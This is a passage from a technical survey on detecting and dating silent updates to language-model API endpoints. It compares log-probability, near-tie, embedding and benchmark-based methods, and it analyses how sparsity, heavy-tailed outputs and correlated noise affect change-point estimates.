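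The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, then needs only three answers to each prompt per check. On the altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method had an AUC of 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 only at $67. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the model had been changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

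These figures are about detection, but near-ties should also be very good for dating. Suppose each of the five prompts gets two answers equally often before an update and only one afterwards. The chance that all 15 answers in a given hour before the update match the new pattern is 1 in 32,768, so the auditor could almost always identify the exact hour. Real ties are less even, and an update may only partly break them, which would make the date less precise.

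However, near-ties do not last. Once a prompt always gives the same answer, it is nearly useless for detecting the next small change, and the auditor has to search for new near-ties. The record then has different coordinates before and after the search, so the methods for several changes no longer apply to the whole record. Near-ties also rarely carry over to a different model. Being a near-tie for one model multiplies a prompt's odds of being one for another by only 1.07.

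*One Token Is Enough* (2026) also relies on one-token answers, but it uses stable tendencies, such as which numbers a model picks most often when asked for a random one, to identify which model an endpoint serves.

### Tokens, features and embeddings of longer answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) ask a model to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, collect about ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each, and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the model has changed, answers from the same period will match each other more often than answers from different periods.

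The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average number of matches within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two. If one-token answers change from 50% A and 50% B to 80% A and 20% B, the statistic is $0.50 + 0.68 - 2\times0.50 = 0.18$. This equals $0.3^2 + 0.3^2$, the sum of the squared changes in the two shares. The statistic therefore estimates $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $\delta$ has one coordinate for the share of each token at each position. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 50 positions gives 6.4 million coordinates per prompt, and the test sums the squared changes over all of them without using sparsity.

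At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power was 77.4% against a set of quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. The AUC on TinyChange was probably low because most of the changes there were much smaller. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based alternative that compares an endpoint's answers with the token probabilities of a trusted local copy, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

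Another option is to reduce each answer to interpretable features. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with OpenAI models and measured properties such as length, sentiment and vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each feature's distribution between two sets of text. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves.

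They then mixed text from two models to see how small a difference each feature could reveal. With 11,000 texts per set, word count distinguished two sets in 97% of cases when their shares of the newer model's text differed by three percentage points, but never when they differed by two. With 22,000 texts per set, it succeeded in 84% of cases when the difference was two points and failed when it was one. Collecting thousands of texts for every reading would be expensive, though detecting a complete change of model should take far fewer.

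An embedding captures more of an answer's meaning. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and embed the answers. They compare two readings by energy distance, which is twice the average distance between embeddings from different readings, minus the average distance within each of the two readings. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

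They tested this on a model they hosted themselves, taking a reading every hour. Changing the model family, the model version or the serving software, or switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, set off an alarm at the next reading. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 readings to detect. They did not test light fine-tuning, so their results can't be ranked against those from TinyChange.

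### Scores on fixed questions

Benchmark accuracy is easy to interpret, but it discards most of the information in an answer. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a compressed model can match the original's accuracy while many individual answers change from right to wrong or wrong to right.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes better use of the scores by comparing the two versions question by question. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 780 after it. If the scores are treated as two separate samples, a drop this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Now suppose 40 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these 60 answers and calculates the chance of getting at least 40 heads in 60 fair coin tosses, which is less than 1%. Some answers also flip when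 the model hasn't changed, so the number of flips alone is not evidence of an update.

Harder questions can be more informative. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its answers, including its wrong ones, are stable and distinctive. The method detected all 155 model substitutions tested, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, or nearly 5,900 dollars a year if repeated hourly. Swapping one model for another is also a much larger change than most in TinyChange.

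| Measurement | Access needed | Requests on each side of a comparison | A small change it has detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token log-probabilities | Endpoint returns them | 10 | One step of fine-tuning |
| Near-ties | Text, after a search for prompts | 15 (250 for the reference) | One step of fine-tuning |
| Tokens at each position | Text | 250 | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time |
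| Linguistic features | Text | 11,000 | A 3-point difference in the share of another model's text |
| Embeddings | Text and an embedding model | 800 | 8-bit weights |
| Algebra questions | Text | 1,000 | Deletion of a sixteenth of the weights |

Log-probabilities are the best choice for dating a change where an endpoint returns them, and near-ties are the best choice elsewhere. But both depend on the first token, which would stay the same if a provider shortened answers by making the model more likely to stop. An auditor who also collects some longer answers can record their length without sending more queries.

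### Does an update move only a few coordinates?

Chauvin and colleagues expected a single prompt to be enough because changes such as fine-tuning and quantization usually affect all of a model's weights. But fine-tuning doesn't always do so. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left about 80% of the weights unchanged in one training run and 86% in another. Training on preference data unlike the model's own output left only 6.8% unchanged. The number of changed weights is still a poor guide to how much the outputs change, because a token's probability depends on most of the network. Changing a fifth of the weights could shift every output.

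*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives the most direct evidence about outputs. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At each position in the trained versions' answers to competition mathematics problems, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after training. This divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other, whose training allowed less change. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed the probabilities at many more positions.

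If an auditor tracked 768 such positions in a fixed text, up to about 130 would shift noticeably under the looser training method and up to about 15 under the stricter one. For a record as long as the running example's, a sparse test beats a plain sum only when fewer than about 42 coordinates change. By that standard, the looser method could produce a dense update and the stricter method a sparse one, even though both use reinforcement learning.

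The shifts were largest near the beginning of answers for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This helps methods that use only the first token.

Log-probabilities can change even when the divergence is near zero. If the most likely token goes from 99.9% to 99.95% and a single alternative takes the rest, the divergence is only about 0.00004. But the alternative's probability has halved, so its log-probability has fallen by 0.69. An update can therefore be sparse in probabilities and much denser in log-probabilities.

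The results from TinyChange also suggest dense shifts in log-probabilities. If each update affected only a few prompts, an arbitrary letter used as a prompt would usually miss it, and some prompts would detect updates much better than others, but neither happened. Gao and colleagues found something similar in text. After fine-tuning a model on computer code for one pass through the data, they could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages with more than 50% power. Both results show that an update's effects spread well beyond the training material, but they don't show that it affects all prompts equally.

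Sparsity also depends on how the auditor defines the coordinates. Suppose an update raises a single logit by 1, for a token whose probability was 50%. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so that token's log-probability rises by 0.38 and every other token's falls by 0.62. The change is therefore sparse in the logits but not in the log-probabilities. Subtracting the log-probability of one token whose logit did not change from all the others would make the change sparse again.

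Density matters less when there are few coordinates. An endpoint returns at most 20 log-probabilities for a token. If all 20 move with a total jump of 0.5 noise levels, the left-hand side of Wang and Samworth's dating condition, without its constant, is 0.86, close to the 0.80 in the running example, where 10 of 768 coordinates move.

Embeddings are a harder case because there is no obvious reason for an update to move only a few of their coordinates. Rotating a whole embedding leaves every distance between texts the same, so a model trained only to place similar texts close together would work equally well with any set of axes. But a rotation can turn a sparse jump of (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½), which has the same length and moves all four coordinates. That updates may not be sparse in embeddings is an inference, because none of these studies measured how many coordinates an update moves.

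Spreading the running example's jump over all 768 coordinates would raise inspect's likely dating error to the four to six days estimated earlier. A plain sum of squared CUSUMs avoids this problem because rotating the coordinates does not change it when the noise is uncorrelated and equal in all directions.

The change in Dima and colleagues' features looked sparser than it was, because some features moved too little to show up in a mixture of models. When two sets of 11,000 texts differed by ten percentage points in their mix of models, three of eleven features always showed the difference and five never did. But some of those five, such as the share of long words, clearly separated the models when each set came from only one model.

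Sparsity is most plausible across prompts when the auditor records only the visible answers. At temperature zero, a slight shift in the logits changes an answer only if two tokens are nearly tied for first. At the rates found in the B3IT tests, 768 randomly chosen one-token prompts would include between 4 and 45 with such near-ties. An update could therefore shift the logits on every prompt but change the answers on only a few. Similarly, *One Model, Two Precisions* cites a finding that quantization affects confidence mostly on questions about which the original model was already unsure.

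Updates may also be sparse across topics. A new safety rule, for example, might change the answers to only a few kinds of request. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it, and the results on fine-tuning with code suggest that the effects of training often spread further than intended.

The running example averages the embeddings of all the prompts, which hides this kind of sparsity. Suppose the auditor takes one measurement of the answer to each of 100 prompts, and five of these measurements shift by one noise level in the same direction. The average over all 100 shifts by half of its own noise level. If each prompt has its own coordinate, the jump size is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2 noise levels. Averaging loses nothing if all the prompts shift equally, but separate coordinates let the auditor exploit any sparsity.

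### Changes that leave the mean unmoved

All the dating methods discussed so far look for a change in the average reading. But an update can make a model's answers more varied without shifting their average, as in these ten readings, where the change comes after the fifth:

4, 6, 5, 4, 6, 1, 9, 5, 1, 9.

Both halves average 5, so the CUSUM at the true change point is exactly zero. Its largest absolute value, 4.2, is at 9. To find the real change, subtract 5 from each reading and square the result:

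1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 16, 16, 0, 16, 16.

The average is now 0.8 before the change and 12.8 after it, and the CUSUM of the squares peaks at 5, with a value of 19.0.

A lower sampling temperature is a realistic example, since its main effect is to make answers less varied. This is probably why Leshin and colleagues' monitor took so long to detect a lowered temperature. Log-probabilities calculated before the temperature is applied would not show the change at all.

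An auditor can add the squares to the record as extra coordinates and use the same methods as before. To catch changes in the correlation between coordinates, the auditor also has to add the products of each pair. For 768 coordinates, that makes 295,296 squares and products. Squaring also exaggerates extreme values. A reading five noise levels from its average becomes 25, so a single reading can look like a change.

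Zhao and Feng (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions*, use ranks instead of squares, so a reading's position in the order matters but how extreme it is does not. For each coordinate and candidate date, they rank all the readings and compare the distribution of ranks before and after the date. The comparison gives more weight to the highest and lowest ranks, which makes the method sensitive to changes in spread like the one above. With ten readings, the lowest rank gets about five times as much weight as the middle.

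They then scan both the sum and the maximum of the coordinates' scores. A combined test uses both p-values, so the auditor doesn't have to know the sparsity in advance. They calculate the p-values by shuffling the readings in time while keeping each reading's coordinates together. The theory assumes independent readings. The method looks at each coordinate separately, so it can't detect a change that affects only the correlation between coordinates. It also assumes that values within a coordinate are never equal, which rules out raw answers to near-tie prompts.

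In *Optimal detection of general moment changes*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and extend the use of squares and products. They put a 1 in front of each reading and compute every product of $q$ entries from the resulting list, with repeats allowed. With $q = 2$, the resulting table contains the readings and all their squares and products. With $q = 3$, it also includes triple products, which reveal changes in asymmetry. They compute a CUSUM for the whole table and look for the direction in which it is largest. As with inspect, they then project the readings onto that direction and estimate the date again.

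The error in the date is of order $\sigma^{2q}/\kappa^2$ readings, where $\sigma$ is now an upper limit on the scale of the readings and $\kappa$ is the largest change in the table along any one direction. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. The method allows correlation between successive readings and provides confidence intervals for small jumps, but it needs readings without heavy tails and doesn't use sparsity. If $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the shortest stretch between changes must be much longer than $p(p+\log n)$ readings. For 768 coordinates, that bound is about 596,000 readings, or 68 years of hourly data. For 20 log-probabilities, it is about 550 readings, or 23 days.

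## What goes wrong when some outputs take extreme values?

Most of the dating methods described so far compare averages, and a single extreme value can move an average a long way. How much this matters depends on which output statistics the auditor records.

### Which outputs have heavy tails

Response length is the clearest case. A model generates one token at a time until it samples the token that ends the answer, so the same prompt can get a short answer or a very long one. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts. On average, the 99th-percentile response was 10.8 times as long as the median one, compared with 6.6 times for an exponential distribution.

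The paper suggests that these heavy tails arise because the model sometimes enters a stretch where stopping is very unlikely, such as the middle of a block of structured data. If enough answers have a near-zero chance of stopping at each token, the probability of exceeding $x$ tokens falls like a power of $x$, much more slowly than an exponential. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found milder tails in six example prompts, where the longest response was two to four times the median. Even so, a few long responses could shift the mean while barely moving the median.

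Output lengths seem less extreme in production traffic. *ServeGen* (2025) models them with exponential distributions, and in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) most are between 10 and 1,000 tokens. But both papers pool many different prompts, while an auditor repeats a fixed set. Endpoints also cut off responses at a maximum length, and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) notes that such caps can make the tails lighter. But a high cap helps little. If responses average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 400, a cap of 8,000 still allows a response 19 standard deviations above the average.

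Running time has the same problem, because longer answers take longer to write and small delays per token add up. Log-probabilities have no lower limit. When a token's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, its log-probability drops by 6.9. Endpoints that return only the 20 most likely tokens hide most of these drops.

Other statistics are bounded. Each coordinate of a unit-length embedding is between −1 and 1, and a yes-or-no score is 0 or 1. But a bounded value can still be many noise levels from the average. If a model fails a question once in 1,000 attempts, the score's noise level is about 0.03, so a single failure is about 32 noise levels from the average.

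Averaging the responses within each hour helps less than one might expect. If the probability of exceeding $x$ falls like $1/x^3$, averaging 25 responses makes a reading that is, say, 20 noise levels from its mean only about five times rarer.

### How one reading moves the date

In the first worked example, the ten readings were 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, 6, 5, 6, 7, and the CUSUM peaked at the true change point, 6. This example changes the ninth reading from 6 to 16. The table shows the CUSUM for the original readings, for the altered ones, and after each of two simple remedies. Clipping replaces any reading above 8 with 8, and ranking replaces each reading with its position in the sorted list.

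| Candidate $t$ | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readings | 2.53 | **4.65** | 3.73 | 3.64 | 2.95 |
| Ninth reading is 16 | 5.69 | 8.52 | 8.56 | **9.96** | 1.90 |
| Clipped at 8 | 3.16 | **5.42** | 4.69 | 4.90 | 2.74 |
| Ranks | 4.43 | **7.42** | 6.21 | 6.32 | 3.69 |

One reading moves the estimate two places, and either remedy restores it. The ranks would be the same if the ninth reading were 16,000.

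Extreme readings distort the CUSUM most near the ends of a record, where one side of the split has few other readings to average them with. In the running example, the change gives each affected coordinate a noise-free CUSUM of 3.7. A single reading that is too high by 20 times the noise level, a day before the end, produces a CUSUM of 4.1 on its own. The same reading in the middle of the record would add only 0.4.

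Even a small addition matters near the change, because neighbouring dates have almost equal scores. Suppose the auditor knows the jump direction and has combined the coordinates into one series with a jump of 0.5. If a reading soon after the change is off by 20 noise levels toward the old average, least squares will tend to place the change just after that reading. This can happen with readings up to about 80 hours after the true date.

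### What the guarantees assume about tails

Wang and Samworth prove their results for normal noise, and Kaul and colleagues allow two broader classes. Sub-Gaussian noise has tails that fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution, and the class includes every bounded variable. Sub-exponential noise has tails that fall at least exponentially fast, as in the Laplace distribution.

Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, or t3, belongs to neither class. Its tail probability falls like $1/x^3$. The table shows how many of the running example's about 1.66 million values (2,160 readings of 768 coordinates) would be extreme under each distribution at the same noise level.

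| Noise | Values beyond 5 noise levels | Values beyond 20 noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | practically none |
| Laplace | 1,400 | practically none |
| t3 | 5,400 | 88 |

Sub-exponential noise raises the power of the logarithm by one half in Kaul and colleagues' main condition for the limit distribution. In the running example, the jump would have to be 2.8 times as large, or the record nearly eight times as long, to compensate. The extra factor comes from the first few readings after the change. Sums of many Laplace values behave much like normal ones, but sums of only a few have heavier tails, and the proof has to bound these sums in every coordinate at once. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the extra factor is unavoidable but have not proved it.

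### Heavy tails make sparsity less useful

*Robust mean change point testing in high-dimensional data with heavy tails* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out how strong a change must be for any test to detect it under heavy-tailed noise. The paper classifies noise by which of its moments are finite. The $\alpha$-th moment is the average of the noise's absolute value raised to the power $\alpha$, and noise with a finite moment at a larger $\alpha$ has lighter tails. For t3 noise, the moment is finite for every $\alpha$ below 3.

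They measure the strength of a change as before, by the squared jump times the effective sample size. For $\alpha \ge 2$, the minimax rate is

$$\min\Bigl\{p^{\max(2/\alpha,\,1/2)},\ k\,(p/k)^{2/\alpha}\Bigr\} + \log\log(8n),$$

up to a factor of at most $\log\log(8n)$ on the first term. The second expression in the braces is the only one that depends on the sparsity $k$. When $\alpha$ is below 4, it is never the smaller of the two, so a test gains nothing from the fact that only a few coordinates moved.

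The table converts these rates into jump sizes for the running example. It sets all constants to one and leaves out the terms in $\log\log n$.

| Noise | Jump needed if 1 coordinate moves | Jump needed if all 768 move |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Laplace | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Finite fourth moment | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Finite third moment | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Finite variance only | 1.2 | 1.2 |

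Sparsity halves the required jump when the noise is normal, but makes no difference with the other kinds of noise at this number of coordinates. With a million coordinates, sparsity would help somewhat under Laplace noise, but it wouldn't help at any number of coordinates if the noise had only three finite moments.

Extreme values raise the threshold that a sparse test needs to separate coordinates that moved from coordinates that are merely noisy. The threshold has to exceed the largest noise value, which is about $\sqrt{2\log p}$ for $p$ normal values but can be as large as $p^{1/\alpha}$ when the noise has only $\alpha$ finite moments.

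This argument is strongest when the change is next to an end of the record, where a test has only one or two readings to average. Li and colleagues show that if the change is far enough from both ends and the noise has a finite fourth moment, a test can come close to the rate for normal noise. For ten of 768 coordinates, their condition requires about 210 readings on each side, or nearly nine days in the running example. Right after an alarm, the auditor won't have that many readings since the change. The result also doesn't cover t3 noise, which has no finite fourth moment.

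The test uses a median of means, which splits the readings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose nine readings form the groups (5, 6, 7), (6, 5, 7) and (6, 90, 6). The overall average is 15.3, but the group averages are 6, 6 and 34, and their median is 6 because the reading of 90 affects only the third group's average.

All of these rates are for detection and assume independent coordinates. They don't measure how much less accurate the estimated date becomes under heavy tails. For a single series, Li and colleagues find that heavy tails don't change the detection rate, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding the coordinates that moved.

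### Limiting the weight of each reading

Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2021), in *On robust learning in the canonical change point problem*, study how to estimate the date of a change. Least squares penalizes a reading by its squared distance from the fitted average, so a reading ten times as far away gets a hundred times the penalty. The Huber loss is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones. Its extreme case, the absolute loss, is linear at all distances.

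When the candidate date moves past a reading, the score changes by the difference between that reading's penalties under the old and new averages. This difference has no limit with least squares. With the absolute loss, it can never exceed the size of the jump, because a reading outside the range between the two averages counts the same as one at the nearer average. In the running example, with normal noise apart from one bad reading, an error of 20 noise levels outweighs 80 ordinary readings under least squares. Under the absolute loss, the bad reading can outweigh only about five, however large its error.

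If the probability of noise larger than $x$ falls like $x^{-\gamma}$, the probability of a dating error larger than $x$ falls no faster than $x^{-\gamma}$ with least squares, but exponentially with the Huber or absolute loss. For a single series, all of these methods still have the usual error rate and differ only in the spread of their errors.

Mukherjee and colleagues also simulated the limit distributions for a jump of 0.5 noise levels, as in the running example. The table gives their quantiles as approximate hours on each side of the estimated date, assuming the auditor knows the jump direction. The t6 distribution has six degrees of freedom and lighter tails than t3.

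| Noise | Least squares, 95% interval | Absolute loss, 95% interval | Least squares, 99% interval | Absolute loss, 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 | 62 | 81 | 112 |
| t6 | 45 | 45 | 81 | 81 |
| t3 | 45 | 27 | 83 | 49 |

At this jump size, heavy tails barely widen the least-squares interval. However, the absolute loss gives a narrower interval with t3 noise, because most t3 readings lie much closer to their average than normal readings with the same standard deviation. With normal noise, the absolute loss makes the interval 37% wider.

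Milder remedies lose less precision under normal noise. For small jumps, clipping at twice the noise level widens the interval by only about 1% under normal noise and narrows it by about a third under t3 noise. Using ranks widens it by about 5% under normal noise and nearly halves it under t3 noise.

The choice of loss matters more when there are many dates to estimate. Suppose an auditor tracks $m$ endpoints, each with its own change. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the largest dating error grows at least as fast as $m^{1/\gamma}$ with least squares, but only like $\log m$ with the absolute loss. For 700 endpoints and $\gamma = 3$, the gap is small, with $m^{1/\gamma} = 8.9$ and $\log m = 6.6$. When $\gamma$ is close to 2, $m^{1/\gamma}$ rises to about 26.

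They also consider a boundary that depends on $p$ features of each observation instead of on time, as might happen if a provider sent only certain kinds of request to a new model. The Huber estimator's error is of order $(p/n)\log(n/p)$ however heavy the tails are, and no method can do much better. The bound for least squares is larger by a factor of roughly the largest noise value in the record, which for $\gamma = 3$ grows like $n^{1/3}$. This is only an upper bound, so least squares may do better. In both problems, "growing dimension" means more boundary parameters to estimate. The running example has many coordinates but only one date to estimate, so neither result applies to it directly.

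### Simulations with many coordinates

Liu and Liu tested heavy tails in the setting closest to the auditor's, with 600 readings of 100 to 300 coordinates each. They ran two versions of U-PRA, their method for refining a rough date by projection. One version compares averages, while the other compares every reading before a candidate date with every reading after it and records only the sign of each difference. A sign is bounded however extreme the readings are, so the theory for the second version holds even when the readings have no finite variance.

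The first test measured false alarms in records without a change, at a target rate of 5%. With t3 noise, the version based on averages raised an alarm in at most 1% of records, while the sign-based version stayed between 2% and 6%. Extreme readings inflate the reweighted data from which the average-based version calculates its threshold. This makes the threshold too high, so that version also misses real changes.

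They also repeated their dating simulations under heavy-tailed noise, with three changes per record. The table shows the average worst dating error, in readings, with a window of 100 readings on each side. Brackets give the share of records in which the method found exactly three changes. In the contaminated case, the noise is normal, but in about one reading in ten every coordinate shifts by 5 in the same direction.

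| Noise | U-PRA with averages | U-PRA with signs | inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 (99%) | 0.8 (99%) | 20.1 (63%) |
| t3 | 11.4 (92%) | 1.1 (99%) | 83.6 (0%) |
| t2 | 125.7 (20%) | 1.6 (99%) | 87.4 (0%) |
| Contaminated | 77.1 (44%) | 3.0 (99%) | 86.2 (0%) |

With each kind of heavy-tailed noise, inspect reported too many changes in practically every record. Wang and Samworth designed the method for normal noise, and Liu and Liu used its default threshold, so a higher threshold might reduce the number of false changes. However, it would also make inspect miss more of the real ones.

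The sign-based version loses little accuracy under normal noise if the window is wide enough. Its error was 0.7 readings instead of 0.6 with a window of 80, but 2.0 instead of 0.6 with a window of 60. Narrow windows are a greater problem when there are extreme values. With a window of 60, the sign-based version found the right number of changes in the contaminated records only a third of the time.

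Extreme values also make the margins of error less reliable. In the contaminated records, with a window of 100, nominal 95% intervals based on averages contained the true date in only 69% to 79% of cases, while the sign-based intervals contained it in 89% to 93%.

### What clipping and ranking do to the jump

A robust method also measures jumps differently. In the sign-based version, the jump in a coordinate is the probability that a reading from after the change is higher than one from before it, minus the probability that it is lower. Each affected coordinate in the running example moves by 0.16 noise levels, which gives a sign-based jump of 0.09. This measure can't exceed 1, so it is nearly the same for a shift of five noise levels as for one of fifty. This doesn't make the estimated date worse, but the auditor can't use the sign-based jump to report how far the output moved.

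A change that affects only rare responses is harder to detect. Suppose every response to a prompt has about 400 tokens, and an update makes 2% of them run to a limit of 8,000. The mean rises by 38%, to 552, while the median stays the same and the sign-based jump is only 0.02. Clipping at 1,000 tokens would reduce the rise in the mean from 152 tokens to 12. If the same update also made the other responses 10% shorter, the mean would still rise, but the sign-based jump would be strongly negative.

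Taking logarithms of the lengths is a compromise. A 10% increase becomes the same jump for short and long answers, and a response at the length limit counts for more than it would after clipping. But logarithms alone don't remove heavy tails. In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, the logarithm of the length roughly follows a t distribution with 3.5 degrees of freedom, which has no finite fourth moment. The limit on response length bounds the largest values.

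The auditor can also add a yes-or-no coordinate that records whether each response reached the limit. For yes-or-no scores, the sign-based jump equals the difference between the two averages, so a rank-based method loses none of the shift in this coordinate.

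## What goes wrong when successive readings are correlated?

The ±44-hour interval for the running example assumes that the noise in one hour's reading is unrelated to the noise in the previous hour's. This may not be true of a shared service, because a disturbance can last long enough to affect consecutive readings.

### Why identical requests get different results

At any temperature above zero, an endpoint deliberately makes new random draws for each request, so this noise doesn't carry over from hour to hour. But answers also vary at temperature zero. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests to an open model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

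The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and batch size affects the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can change the auditor's results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of this variation. When Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26, so providers have a reason not to do this.

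Hardware also affects the readings, and Chauvin and colleagues note that successive requests are likely to reach different graphics processors. Over two weeks, the log-probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for their one-letter prompt fluctuated around steady averages.

These conditions probably persist. A server that is busy at two o'clock is usually still busy at three, and an endpoint may run on the same group of processors for days. None of this work measures how long such conditions last, so the auditor has to estimate the correlation from the record. A move to different processors for one week could count as either persistent noise or a short-lived silent change, because no sharp line separates the two.

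### The long-run variance

A first-order autoregressive series is the simplest model of persistent noise. Each hour's noise is a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous hour's, plus something new:

$$W_t = \varphi W_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Readings $h$ hours apart then have correlation $\varphi^h$. The variance of a sum of $m$ readings includes every pair's covariance, so

$$\frac{1}{m}\operatorname{Var}(W_1+\dots+W_m) = \sigma^2\Bigl[1+2\sum_{h=1}^{m-1}\Bigl(1-\frac hm\Bigr)\varphi^h\Bigr].$$

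As $m$ grows, the right-hand side approaches

$$\sigma^2(1+2\varphi+2\varphi^2+\cdots) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}.$$

This limit is the long-run variance. When jumps are small, the estimated date depends on sums over many readings, so the long-run variance replaces $\sigma^2$ in the formula for the interval.

| Correlation from hour to hour, $\varphi$ | Long-run variance | Equivalent number of independent readings | 95% half-width |
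|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,160 | 44 hours |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1,440 | 66 hours |
| 0.5 | 3 | 720 | 132 hours |
| 0.8 | 9 | 240 | 397 hours |

With $\varphi = 0.5$, the correlation has fallen to 0.06 after four hours, but the interval is still three times as wide.

A cleverer method can't avoid this when the jump is small. Suppose the analyst knows the jump and $\varphi$, and subtracts half of the previous reading from each one. The remaining noise is independent. For two candidate dates $\Delta$ hours apart, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is now

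$$\frac{\Delta+4}{3}\cdot\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sigma^2},$$

compared with $\Delta\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ for independent readings. Dates more than two hours apart are harder to tell apart than before, but neighbouring dates are easier, because a sudden jump stands out against noise that moves slowly. Correlation can therefore make a large jump easier to date, which is why the tripled width applies only to small ones.

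Correlation also limits how much the auditor gains by collecting more responses each hour. Suppose each hourly reading averages 25 responses, and half of its variance comes from server conditions that all 25 share. If the shared part has $\varphi = 0.5$ and the rest is independent, the long-run variance is $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$, and the interval is ±88 hours. Collecting 400 responses an hour shrinks only the independent part, so the interval narrows to about ±67 hours. If all of the original variance had been independent, the interval with 400 responses would have been about ±3 hours.

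The problem is likely to be worst for the most sensitive measurements. Log-probabilities contain no sampling noise, so server conditions can account for nearly all of their variation. An auditor who averages only a few sampled answers may find much less correlation, so the value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

### Changes that never happened

An auditor who overlooks the correlation will report false changes as well as intervals that are too narrow. With $\varphi = 0.5$, the noise in a CUSUM has a standard deviation of about 1.7 instead of 1, so the earlier threshold of 5 is only 2.9 standard deviations. More than a hundred of the 768 coordinates would probably cross it in a record without a change.

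Summing over all the coordinates makes the error worse. With correlated noise, the squared CUSUMs add up to about 2,300 on most dates, nearly 40 standard deviations above the expected 768.

*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* reports simulations on records of 400 or 800 readings, with 250 or 500 coordinates per reading. Two tests designed for independent readings had false-alarm rates of 3% to 9% when the readings were independent, but raised a false alarm in every record when correlation extended over just two readings. The paper's own tests, which allow for correlation, had false-alarm rates between 2.0% and 8.4%, against a target of 5%.

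Shuffling the readings to calculate a p-value doesn't help, because shuffling destroys the correlation. If an auditor compares ten consecutive hourly log-probabilities with the next ten, and $\varphi = 0.5$, a shuffling test set to a 5% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm about a fifth of the time. The accuracy figures for log-probabilities on the TinyChange benchmark don't reflect this problem. Chauvin and colleagues simulated server noise by mixing in random requests, but they drew each set of ten responses at random from 10,000, so persistent server conditions had no effect.

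### Measuring the noise when the record contains a change

To correct for correlation, the auditor has to estimate the long-run variance, but a real change distorts the usual estimate. Subtracting one average from the whole record leaves the readings before the change on one side of zero and those after it on the other, so the change looks like persistent noise.

In the running example, the projected series has a jump of 0.5. A change in the middle of the series adds $0.5^2/4 = 0.0625$ to the estimated variance and nearly as much to the estimated covariance at every short lag. One such term is negligible, but an estimate that includes lags of up to 24 hours in both directions sums 49 of them, which total about 3. This doubles the estimated long-run variance and the width of the interval.

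A larger jump inflates the noise estimate further and can hide the change. With 24-hour lags, the CUSUM divided by the estimated noise peaks at no more than about 6.7, however large the jump. With lags of up to a week, the limit is about 2.7, so a change in the middle of the record could not reach a threshold of 5.

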